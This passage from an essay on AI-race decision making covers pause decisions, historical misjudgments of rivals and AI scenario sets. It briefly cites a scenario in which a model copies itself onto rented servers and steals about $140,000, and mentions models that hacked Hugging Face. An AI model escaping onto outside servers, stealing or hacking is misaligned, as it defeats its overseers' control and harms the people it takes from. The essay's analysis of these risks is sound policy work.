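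The board can also list the assumptions that the conclusion needs. The memo's argument is that a pause achieves little because a less safe model will arrive anyway. This requires the rival to match the developer's model, release it, and be less careful (steps 4 to 6). If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the argument has about a 51% chance of holding, compared with 17% for the full memo. The other five steps make the memo more convincing but its exact sequence less likely, and the board can reject all five without refuting the argument.

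A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. The board could ask how likely the rival is to release a matching model by September if the developer pauses, and how likely if it doesn't. Suppose the answers are 80% and 75%. The rival would then probably release anyway, and pausing adds only five percentage points, even though the memo makes the release look like a result of the pause.

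Forecasts of what a rival will do if a developer pauses can mislead if the question is too vague. Developers are more likely to pause after an alarming incident, and the same incident may alarm the rival. A forecaster who accounts for this will give a lower chance that the rival releases after a pause, even if the pause itself has no effect. The question should therefore specify a pause decided on the evidence the board has now. The board will also never learn what would have happened under the choice it rejected.

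Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that experts' advantage in forecasting grew when they supposed that Iran got the bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they supposed a nuclear war before 2022. This suggests that conditional forecasts may be more useful for an ordinary six-week pause than for a world with superintelligence. Tetlock and colleagues also propose that opposing schools agree in advance on bets about the questions that divide them. Marcus and the AI Futures Project could have agreed on such bets about when AI agents would be reliable enough to speed up research.

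Support theory predicts that people will judge a story less likely when the alternative is described in more detail. A board that has read an eight-step story about losing the lead should therefore read an equally detailed one in which the rival stops too. The board must still make its probabilities add up to one, because Tetlock's experts imagined many alternatives and ended up judging all of them too likely.

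How hard a story is to write is weak evidence about how likely its ending is. Lifland told Filan that the group had tried to write a good ending for *AI 2027* that would work even if a delay of two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but couldn't find one that seemed realistic. He thought this was worth knowing, and it may be. But Kahneman and Tversky hypothesized that people underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Such outcomes are hard to turn into one good story. The group later wrote a scenario with a longer slowdown, Plan A, which its members consider unlikely.

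The AI Futures Project recommends external reviewers and "what if?" questions. What if alignment is much harder than expected? What if the chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator? What if there is more time, and China builds its own chip supply chain? Feduzi offers some theoretical support for such questions, concluding that counterfactual reasoning does more to widen a set of scenarios and counter confirmation bias than looking for evidence against the existing scenarios.

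What reviewers check matters more than how many there are. Many people reviewed *AI 2027* before publication, yet titotal later found serious problems in its timeline models. *The practical value of flawed models* is by someone who had run the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero, but had missed many of the problems that titotal found. A board that wants its memo tested should give the critic the calculations as well as the story, and enough time to redo them.

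## When stories about a rival were wrong, and when they were right

A critic who redoes the board's calculations still has to guess the chance that the rival carries on. Governments have made such guesses before, and in some cases historians now know what the rival was doing. American officials overestimated the German atomic bomb project and the Soviet missile force, while many outsiders underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme.

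### The German bomb

In 1939 there was good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the year before, and according to HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research two years before the United States did.

American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June Arthur Compton, who ran the American project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about German work, and assumed that German physicists knew as much as his own and would therefore do what he wanted to do.

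Compton was right about what the Germans knew. But *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme that month. His armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. According to *The Race for the Bomb* (Nuclear Museum), German scientists continued their research, but nobody organised it into an industrial programme like the Manhattan Project.

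According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, the American decision of 1942 was nevertheless correct on the evidence then available. That seems fair, since even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly justified a large effort. The project leaders' slow response to later evidence is harder to defend.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb project was making no progress. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily follow the movements of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely. But he would not consider the matter settled until someone had explained away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material.

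Groves was right that failing to see a factory doesn't prove there isn't one. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the spies were to see a real one. If he had started with a 50% chance that Germany had a bomb factory, and the spies would have noticed it nine times out of ten, their finding nothing would have lowered the chance to about 9%. That might still justify some precautions, but it doesn't suggest a close race. Groves waited for an explanation of every report, which made it almost impossible for the evidence to change his plans.

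The Alsos mission, a team of Allied scientists and intelligence officers, followed the armies into Europe to find out. At Strasbourg in November 1944, it captured papers showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called this evidence "irrefutable", according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. Groves seems to have been fully convinced only in spring 1945, once the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

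The project went on anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 because his reason for joining no longer existed. Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. In *Rotblat Account*, he gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who had shared his original motive but stayed. Most often, they wanted to find out whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He also remembers Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he wrote this decades later and gives only the gist.

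By the time the fear of a German atomic bomb proved wrong, the Manhattan Project no longer depended on it. Similarly, a training run that begins because a rival seems close can continue even if the rival turns out to be far behind, because customers and investors will still want the model they have come to expect.

The American effort also helped to create a real rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that without it, the Soviets could not have stolen its secrets and built their own bomb so quickly. American experts then made the opposite mistake and underestimated a rival. The historian Houghton writes that they mostly agreed the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1953, and were wrong by almost four years.

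### The missile gap

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets were giving their intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) programme an extremely high priority, and possibly a "crash" one. Many American experts came to believe that the Soviets were ahead and might soon be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack.

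An essay by the CIA (1975) attributes the long dispute that followed to "an information gap of major proportions". Analysts extensively re-examined the evidence for the 1960 estimate, the US State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. In June 1961 they replaced it with the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), which lasted three months.

New evidence ended the dispute. The CORONA satellites, which the National Security Archive describes as a broad search system, had been photographing the Soviet Union since August 1960. Analysts had also learned that missile sites in the field closely resembled those at the Soviet test ranges, so they knew what to look for. Many suspected areas turned out to be empty, and two of the five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes were in places analysts had not suspected.

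The September estimate, the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the Soviet force at 10–25 launchers. The head of Air Force intelligence thought the Soviets had about 50 and would have about 250 by mid-1963, when the main estimate projected 75–125.

The estimate contains enough detail for a rough test of his figure of fifty launchers. Analysts had good coverage of just over half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found perhaps one working complex. The estimate assumes eight launchers for each new complex, so fifty launchers would make about six complexes. If the Soviets had placed six at random and the search covered half the ground, the chance of finding no more than one would be 7 in 64, or about 11%. The Air Force figure is therefore unlikely, but not impossible.

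Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the time, later wrote that the 1961 estimate counted exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. The declassified text gives the wider range, although its low end allows for only a token salvo from a few launchers.

The analysts now thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and to concentrate on a better one. Meanwhile the Soviets had built 250–300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly within reach of Europe. Their missile effort was large, but most of it did not threaten American territory. Soviet propaganda had encouraged the mistake by exaggerating the ICBM force.

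People still disagree about how much the false gap affected American procurement. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, it led the United States to rush ICBMs into service, which is why a president now has only a few minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in 1974 that high estimates had not made American planners dramatically overreact (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023, *A Misleading Metaphor*). Both could be right, because a scare can speed up a weapon's deployment without determining how many a country finally buys.

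The September estimate kept one older belief, that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. This proved correct. The United States let its numbers level off, partly to encourage Soviet restraint, but the Soviets went on to build more. Someone who had concluded in 1961 that the Soviets didn't want a large missile force would have been wrong too.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

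In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. It destroyed its stocks in 1971–72 and converted the facilities, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland. Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971, and negotiated the final text with the United States. The two countries dropped the on-site inspections that the British draft had included.

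Many outsiders thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to cheat on a large scale. The Americans had given up biological weapons partly because they doubted their military value, and it was natural to expect Soviet leaders to share that doubt. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military microbiology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years.

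The Soviet Union began a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked under the cover of civilian bodies, including the ministries of health and agriculture, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1990 the American and British governments formally accused Moscow of violating the treaty. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, took Moscow's written denial to the deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true.

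Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former weapons scientists for their history of the Soviet biological weapons programme, conclude that Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. They are less sure how much this explains the anthrax programme's huge growth. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying that it "may have led to" that growth. The Soviet government had also spent decades spreading invented stories about American germ warfare, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). These stories may have made the false belief easier for some officials to accept.

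This is the best of the three precedents for the fear of pausing alone. The United States stopped its biological weapons programme, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons and expanded its own programme. But the American halt didn't start the Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s, and the United States could withstand its mistake because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A developer that depends on its lead in AI has less protection against a similar mistake.

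Inspections might have exposed some of the Soviet factories and shown Soviet officials that the American ones had really closed.

### Filling in what nobody can see

Mirror-imaging is analysts' term for assuming that a rival will think and act as you would. Compton expected the Germans to want a bomb as urgently as he did. Outsiders who saw little use in biological weapons expected Soviet leaders to agree. Soviet officials who were cheating expected the Americans to cheat too. The missile gap is a less clear example, but those who expected the Soviets to deploy their first ICBM in large numbers also failed to consider Soviet reasons for waiting.

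Considering the rival's point of view is still worthwhile if the planner also considers the rival's circumstances, as Pierre Wack's team at Shell did with Iran. A planner thinking about a Chinese developer should ask what it would do with fewer advanced chips and less capital. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that spreading AI through industry suits China's strengths, which include its factories and its data from particular sectors.

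Institutions often fill the remaining gaps with whatever suits them. In his memo, Compton called for faster work on the bomb, his own project. The highest missile estimate came from the Air Force, which would get many of the new missiles. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth in doubting the missile gap, but they also competed with the Air Force for money. According to Costlow and colleagues, Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War said the main cause of their country's arms build-up was a powerful commission's effort to keep weapons development and production stable.

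People who benefit from a claim can still be right. American hawks had their own reasons to accuse the Soviets of cheating on biological weapons, and the Soviets were cheating. But when the source of a claim benefits from it, a board should get a second estimate from someone who would benefit from a different answer.

### Whether talk of a race can cause one

Unlike the earlier stories about rivals, a story about an AI race may become true because people believe it and start racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race rhetoric and of an actual race. They warned that competition could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

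Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a stronger claim, writing in a 2026 chapter that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). According to the report by Amadori and colleagues, the actual race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

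The Transformer article, which draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes who gains from the story. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's later advice to the Trump administration mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

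The article's evidence about China is mostly about plans and money. The government's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The state has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power. The developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

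This is reasonable evidence about China's public priorities, but the Soviet case shows how little public documents can reveal about a secret programme. The evidence about computing power is stronger, because large data centres are hard to hide. The sources are also less independent of one another than they seem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise denies that a race is under way, but two of its authors also wrote the paper with Rendall, which partly relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh.

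A story that China is racing to build AGI could cause a race. American officials who believed it would loosen safety rules at home and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials would then conclude that America means to dominate them and put more into AGI, which would seem to prove the Americans right.

A small change in one side's estimate might be enough to cause this. In the invented example used earlier, stopping was less risky if the rival had less than about a 78% chance of continuing. Suppose both sides face those figures and each thinks the other is 70% likely to continue, so both should stop. If a speech then raises one side's estimate to 80%, that side continues, and the other sees this and continues too. Each now has evidence that the speech was right, although neither would have continued without it.

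Some evidence supports the middle of this sequence. When the American government published its AI Action Plan in 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails, though this is a single remark. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a broader "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's response. But the controls would probably provoke a response whatever the White House said. Talk matters here mainly because it helps such policies win support.

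Critics of the self-fulfilling account reply that the competition is real whatever people say about it. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2026, sees two barely controlled races, one among about five companies and the other between the superpowers. Even writers who dislike the race metaphor accept much of this. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged real competition for scarce researchers and China's ambition to lead. oiip's *The Great AI Game* describes states and firms using many policies to deny competitors access to AI infrastructure. CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) says many nations are working to apply AI for military advantage.

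Costlow and colleagues object more fundamentally that countries arm mostly for reasons of their own. They cite a classified RAND study, finished in 1973, which found that American and Soviet responses to each other were slow and too varied to fit any general model. A Pentagon history completed in 1981 reached a similar conclusion. Harold Brown, a defence secretary of the late 1970s, said more bluntly, "When we build, they build. When we cut, they build." China kept a small nuclear force for decades while the superpowers had huge ones, then began expanding it after the American stockpile had shrunk by more than 80%.

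Costlow and colleagues want the United States to be more prepared to strengthen its nuclear forces, so they too reached a conclusion that suits them. That conclusion weakens both sides of the argument about AI, because if rivals mostly follow their own plans, American rhetoric is unlikely to start a Chinese race and American restraint is unlikely to prevent one.

Talk probably matters most when a rival is still undecided. Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever American newspapers said about him. China may not yet have decided whether to pursue superintelligence at any cost. If so, a story that convinces its leaders that America has already decided could do real harm. Competition over chips and military uses of AI doesn't show that China has decided, because a country can compete hard over both without trying to build superintelligence first.

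### What to ask about a rival

The historical cases suggest some questions for a board whose members say that a rival will carry on.

1. What has someone observed, and what have people inferred? Compton's warning contained no observations of Germany at all.
2. How much of the relevant ground has anyone searched, and would a search have found the thing? Without this, "we saw nothing" could mean almost anything.
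3. Does the plan make sense with the rival's money, chips and deadlines?
4. Who produced the estimate, and has anyone with a different interest checked it?
5. What does the rival believe about us? Soviet officials may have expanded anthrax production in response to an American programme that no longer existed.
6. On what date will we look again, and who can change the decision then? The Manhattan Project had evidence about Germany but no point at which that evidence could stop the work.

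The board should also write down in advance what evidence would count against the claim. Otherwise it can take both a rival's announcements and its silence as proof of a race, by assuming that a silent rival is racing in secret.

| Claim | What the board should expect if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival is racing to superintelligence | The state gathers scarce chips for one or two developers | Chips stay spread among many firms, which use most of them to serve customers |
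| The rival will carry on if we pause | It sped up, or kept its pace, during earlier pauses | It delayed its own model after learning why we had paused |
| The rival has stopped | Staff move to other work, and outsiders can visit the sites | Closed sites keep adding chips and power |
| The rival has almost caught up | Its models do well on new tests run by outsiders | Its high scores come only from its own demonstrations |

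Some of these signs are easier to fake than others. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and may lead others to spend heavily on copying abilities that don't exist. A demonstration or a speech should therefore change the board's estimate less than a new data centre does. A delayed release should count for more than a speech but less than a data centre, because the rival loses customers by delaying but may only have had trouble finishing the model.

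## Choosing options that hold up in several futures

A board may still not know whether a rival will stop, even after asking good questions about it. The board can then look for a robust option, one that does acceptably well in many scenarios even though it may be best in none. To find one, it needs a set of scenarios, because testing an option against a single scenario shows only how it does in that one.

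*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), published in *Foreign Affairs*, presents a set of scenarios for American AI policy. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman used to build AI systems for the government.

### Eight worlds from three questions

They ask three questions.

1. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time with systems that are superb at some tasks and poor at others?
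2. Are breakthroughs hard to copy, or can a rival catch up quickly through theft, distillation or clever training on older hardware?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using AI and planning to imitate American advances later?

Each question has two answers, which gives eight combinations, or "worlds".

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What the United States would do |
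|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten chip controls to the limit, seek mutual restraint |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Guard its lead, slow down where safety requires it, give allies access |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Stay at the frontier while building defences, work with China to keep AI from terrorists |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Choose between holding back and using a brief lead to strengthen defences |
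| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, get American systems into wide use early |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on spreading the benefits |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Compete to spread systems abroad, perhaps by releasing safe versions openly |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Let expected sales guide investment, make allied systems the default |

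Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow down by itself in World Two, where it has no close rival and nobody can quickly copy its advances. If copying is easy and China isn't racing, they find the case for holding back somewhat stronger than usual, because a breakthrough would soon spread to everyone. They still call holding back risky, since China might race in secret. When China is racing towards a superintelligence that is hard to copy, the only restraint they discuss is a mutual agreement, which they expect to be fragile.

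So a one-sided pause looks attractive to them mainly where the rival has already decided not to race. But China's decision could change. They expect that China would "flip into racing mode overnight" if America reached superintelligence first, and they accept that its choice depends on how fast it thinks AI is advancing. An American pause could therefore move events from a world where China races to one where it doesn't, or the reverse, and the eight boxes don't account for this.

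The set also leaves out whether superintelligence would be dangerous, a question to be added later, once superintelligence is clearly within reach. But a developer deciding whether to pause has to ask it now. Adding it would split each of the four superintelligence worlds in two, bringing the total number of worlds to 12.

### Finding out which world it is

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to pick a base case, the world they think most likely, and check that each policy makes sense there. Officials should then hedge by asking which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. They should also protect against the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and keep a plan ready for all eight worlds.

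An official who is 70% sure of each of the three answers in the base case should give that combination only about a 34% chance of being right, if the answers are independent. The hedging matters because the base case would probably be wrong.

Intelligence agencies would track the pace of frontier progress, how quickly others reproduce new abilities, and changes in Chinese investment, and update the probability of each scenario. Some of this evidence is mixed, because China is close behind in models but far behind in chips. This is probably because a rival can copy a model much more easily than it can build the data centres needed to run millions of copies. The scenario framework includes this distinction, but its second question combines the two. Officials would learn more by tracking a rival's ability to copy models separately from its ability to build data centres.

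A plateau is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, treat a plateau and continued fast progress as almost interchangeable for planning, because nobody in a plateau could be confident that a breakthrough wasn't about to end it. An official who relaxes after a slow year may be wrong to assume that progress has stalled or that it will stay stalled.

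### What other scenario sets hold fixed

A set can only test a policy against the things that vary in it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), vary how governments respond. Their four trajectories are:

- an international halt, for which governments have first built the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous projects;
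- an American national project that races to superintelligence;
- light regulation like today's;
- a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI development.

All four scenarios assume that AI will far surpass human experts and be hard to align. In none of them does the danger turn out to be small, so someone who doubts the danger can't use them to find out what would be lost in a needless halt.

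Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under the halt, medium under the sabotage standoff and high under the other two. The low rating applies to a halt already in force, but a government has to decide whether to try for one. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe to 2%, but an attempt has only a 20% chance of success and failure leaves the risk at 30%. The attempt then carries a risk of about 24%, which isn't low, though it may still be the best choice available.

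*The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, organises five scenarios around the speed of progress and whether one developer or many dominate. Each scenario has two endings. The stories usually show only one reaction by a rival to each move. In one ending, the American president relaxes a joint ban on releasing more capable models by allowing a 12-month pilot, and Beijing does the same "within days". A planner who wants to know what would happen if Beijing waited, or went further, has to write that version.

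Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a one-day workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials and AI researchers. The organisers combined five levels of AI capability, two levels of controllability and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gave 30 combinations, and chose five as scenarios. They chose mostly extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, and they left out most of geopolitics.

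They think people are highly unlikely to be able to control a superintelligence, but they included two futures in which people can, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. That is a good reason to test an unlikely future. Their assumption that weaker systems would be mostly controllable is more doubtful. The models that hacked Hugging Face were far short of superintelligence, and a board today would want a scenario in which such failures become common.

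RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight futures that differ in how centralised AGI development is and which countries gain power. The summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) covers three of them. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens China; in "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States; and in "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction.

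Official bodies have also published sets of scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios built from six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It leaves out any response by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes. It gives no probabilities. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four paths ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) uses four scenarios to question the assumptions behind Canadian policy.

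| Set | What varies | What stays fixed | A rival's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | AI progress, ease of copying, China's strategy | America wants to keep its lead | China's strategy is a starting condition |
| Barnett and Scher | Governments' response | Very capable AI that is hard to align | Central to the sabotage standoff, a risk elsewhere |
| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation, who gains power | AGI is a serious prospect | Part of each future's outcome |
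| Centre for Future Generations | Speed of progress, concentration of development | A shared starting point in 2025 | Told as part of the story |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Capability, controllability, number of developers | Most of geopolitics | Only the number of rivals varies |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | No new British policy | Background to each scenario |

The scenario sets mostly overlook the possibility that countries could cooperate on safety or stop without a public accident first. In the CFG scenario about diplomacy, a model copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000 before Washington calls for a pause in deployment. The halt in RAND's set follows a malfunction. In the British scenario with the most cooperation, earlier incidents led countries to work together. Barnett and Scher are an exception because they allow that leaders could start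 building the means to halt without waiting for a disaster.

A developer is likely to face a different situation, in which it has worrying test results that nobody outside the company has seen. A rival would react differently to a private warning than to a disaster on the news. A board that borrows one of these scenario sets should add a future in which it has to persuade the rival with evidence alone.

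### Testing a policy in each scenario

Policy stress-testing, which British officials also call windtunnelling, means asking how each option would perform in each scenario. The UK government's template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), is a table with options down the side and scenarios across the top. Officials mark each cell "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work".

Chip export controls are a good example because Sullivan and Feldman discuss them in all four worlds where China is racing. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, they would tighten the controls as far as enforcement allows, so the cell is "Robust". If it is achievable but easy to copy, controls are essentially useless if China has developed good chips of its own, but they still buy time if it is copying models by distillation or theft. That cell is "Modify", with a note to find out which is happening.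 If superintelligence is not achievable, controls remain valuable when copying is hard, provided they don't interfere with selling American systems abroad. They do less good if copying is easy and might help China win customers, so an official could reasonably write "Will not work".

The two endings of CFG's scenario about diplomacy test another policy. After the model's escape, the United States and China agree to stop releasing more capable models but let their companies keep developing them internally. In one ending, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems and the two governments can safely relax the ban. In the other, alignment research falls behind, partly because outside scientists can't examine the newest models. The policy works only if safety research goes well, and the ban makes that harder. The right entry is therefore "Modify", and the obvious change is to give trusted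 outside researchers access to the new models from the start. In the scenario, the American government hesitates to do this because it fears military secrets would leak.

The Government Office for Science suggests adding shocks to the scenarios, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expects to work, the end of a familiar trend, or an event nobody expects. One of its examples of the unexpected is universal support for industry safety standards. A board planning for a race could similarly ask what it would do if the rival offered to stop next week. If nobody has thought about acceptable terms or how to check compliance, the offer could lapse while the company is still debating them.

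The three labels are too coarse for a final decision. "Modify" leaves out how much the change would cost and how long it would take, and "Will not work" can mean that an option would waste a month or that it would lead to a catastrophe.

### Searching for the futures where a plan fails

In the methods described so far, planners choose the scenarios first and then test the plan against them. Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed, reverses the order. Analysts start with a proposed plan and use a computer model to run it through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They then search the results for a simple description of the futures where the plan fails, and use those futures as their scenarios. Finally, they change the plan to handle those scenarios and run it again.

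In a small invented example of this procedure, a developer plans to spend six months preparing, by setting up tests, backup systems and a channel to its rival, and then to pause for four months if it finds a dangerous model. The plan works if the danger takes at least six months to appear and the rival needs at least four months to catch up. If each of these times can be any whole number of months from 1 to 12, there are 144 possible futures, and the plan works in 63 of them.

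Of the 81 failures, 60 happen because the danger arrives before the preparations are finished, and only 21 are due solely to the rival's speed. Cutting the preparations from six months to three raises the number of successes from 63 to 90. A board worried about losing its lead would probably have tried to shorten the pause instead, but cutting that from four months to two raises the number only to 77. Making both cuts raises it to 110.

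These counts are not probabilities. The exercise doesn't show that a one-month warning is as likely as a 12-month one, so a plan that works in 90 of the 144 futures doesn't have a 62.5% chance of working. The search only shows which assumption the plan depends on most, and the board can then focus on investigating that assumption.

The method also needs a model that connects choices to results. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for drought, where engineers know fairly well how rain, reservoirs and demand interact. No one has a comparably reliable model of how a rival's managers will respond to a pause. Simulating thousands of futures won't correct a bad rule for the rival's behaviour, so the rule itself has to vary from run to run.

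### Counting regret

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurred. In another invented example, a board has three options and considers three futures. The numbers are payoffs, and higher is better.

| Option | Danger, and the rival follows a pause | Danger, and the rival continues | No danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20 | 30 | 100 |
| Pause alone | 90 | 10 | 50 |
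| Prepare to pause | 70 | 40 | 85 |

To find the regrets, subtract each payoff from the highest one in its column, which is 90, 40 or 100.

| Option | Danger, and the rival follows a pause | Danger, and the rival continues | No danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Pause alone | 0 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Prepare to pause | 20 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

A board that wants to minimize its largest possible regret should prepare. Preparing is the best choice only if there is danger and the rival continues, but it is never much worse than the best choice.

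Now suppose the danger arrives before the preparations are ready, and the payoff from preparing falls to 30 in the future where the rival would have followed a pause. The regret from preparing in that future rises from 20 to 60, so pausing alone, with a largest regret of 50, becomes the better choice. This happens once the payoff from preparing falls below 40, so the board can ask how late the preparations could be before their payoff fell that far.

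This rule ignores probabilities, which is useful when nobody can estimate them but a weakness when somebody can. If the three futures are equally likely, late preparation still has the highest average payoff, about 52 compared with 50 for each of the other options. If the second and third futures stay equally likely, pausing alone has the highest average only when the chance that there is danger and the rival follows the pause exceeds about 35%. A board with decent evidence about the rival should use that evidence to estimate the probabilities, but a board without any can reasonably prefer the option that limits the damage from being wrong.

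A measure can have low regret in one future and high regret in another. Late preparation has a regret of 15 if there is no danger, but 60 if there is danger and the rival would have followed a pause. People sometimes call a measure "low-regret" when they mean only that little is lost by taking it if the danger never appears.

### The cost of a missing future

Regret also depends heavily on which futures the board includes. Someone who is sure that rivals never stop would delete the future in which the rival follows a pause. In the original table, before any delay, that deletion cuts the largest regret from racing from 70 to 10. The largest regret is 15 for preparing and still 50 for pausing alone, so racing wins even though no payoff has changed.

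British pandemic planning relied on too narrow a set of scenarios. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The country's main plan dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Planners assumed that a new flu would spread whatever they did, so they concentrated on coping with the illness and deaths and gave much less thought to stopping a virus from spreading. The government therefore had to improvise mass testing and lockdowns when Covid-19 arrived.

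Officials had listed a new infectious disease other than flu as a separate risk, but they expected a far smaller outbreak. Listing this second future didn't help much because they hadn't considered a severe version of it. The Inquiry criticised the reliance on a single worst case for each risk and recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by planning for only one kind of rival. Its scenarios might include a Chinese company that races ahead and one that obeys a treaty, but no American competitor that quietly hires the developer's researchers during a pause. They might also include a rival that stops, but only for a week.

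Britain's health department has since adapted the government's AI scenarios for its own planning. According to the Government Office for Science, the department kept three of the five scenarios and dropped the two in which progress slows, because it expected advanced AI to exist in any case and thought the important question was how the health system would use it. This saved effort, and progress in 2026 makes a slowdown look less likely than it once did. But in both dropped scenarios, a fall in the value of AI companies sets off a wider market correction in 2028, and in one of them many start-ups collapse. A hospital that depends on a small AI supplier would want a plan for that, however capable the best models were.

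### Whether robust options survive a short deadline

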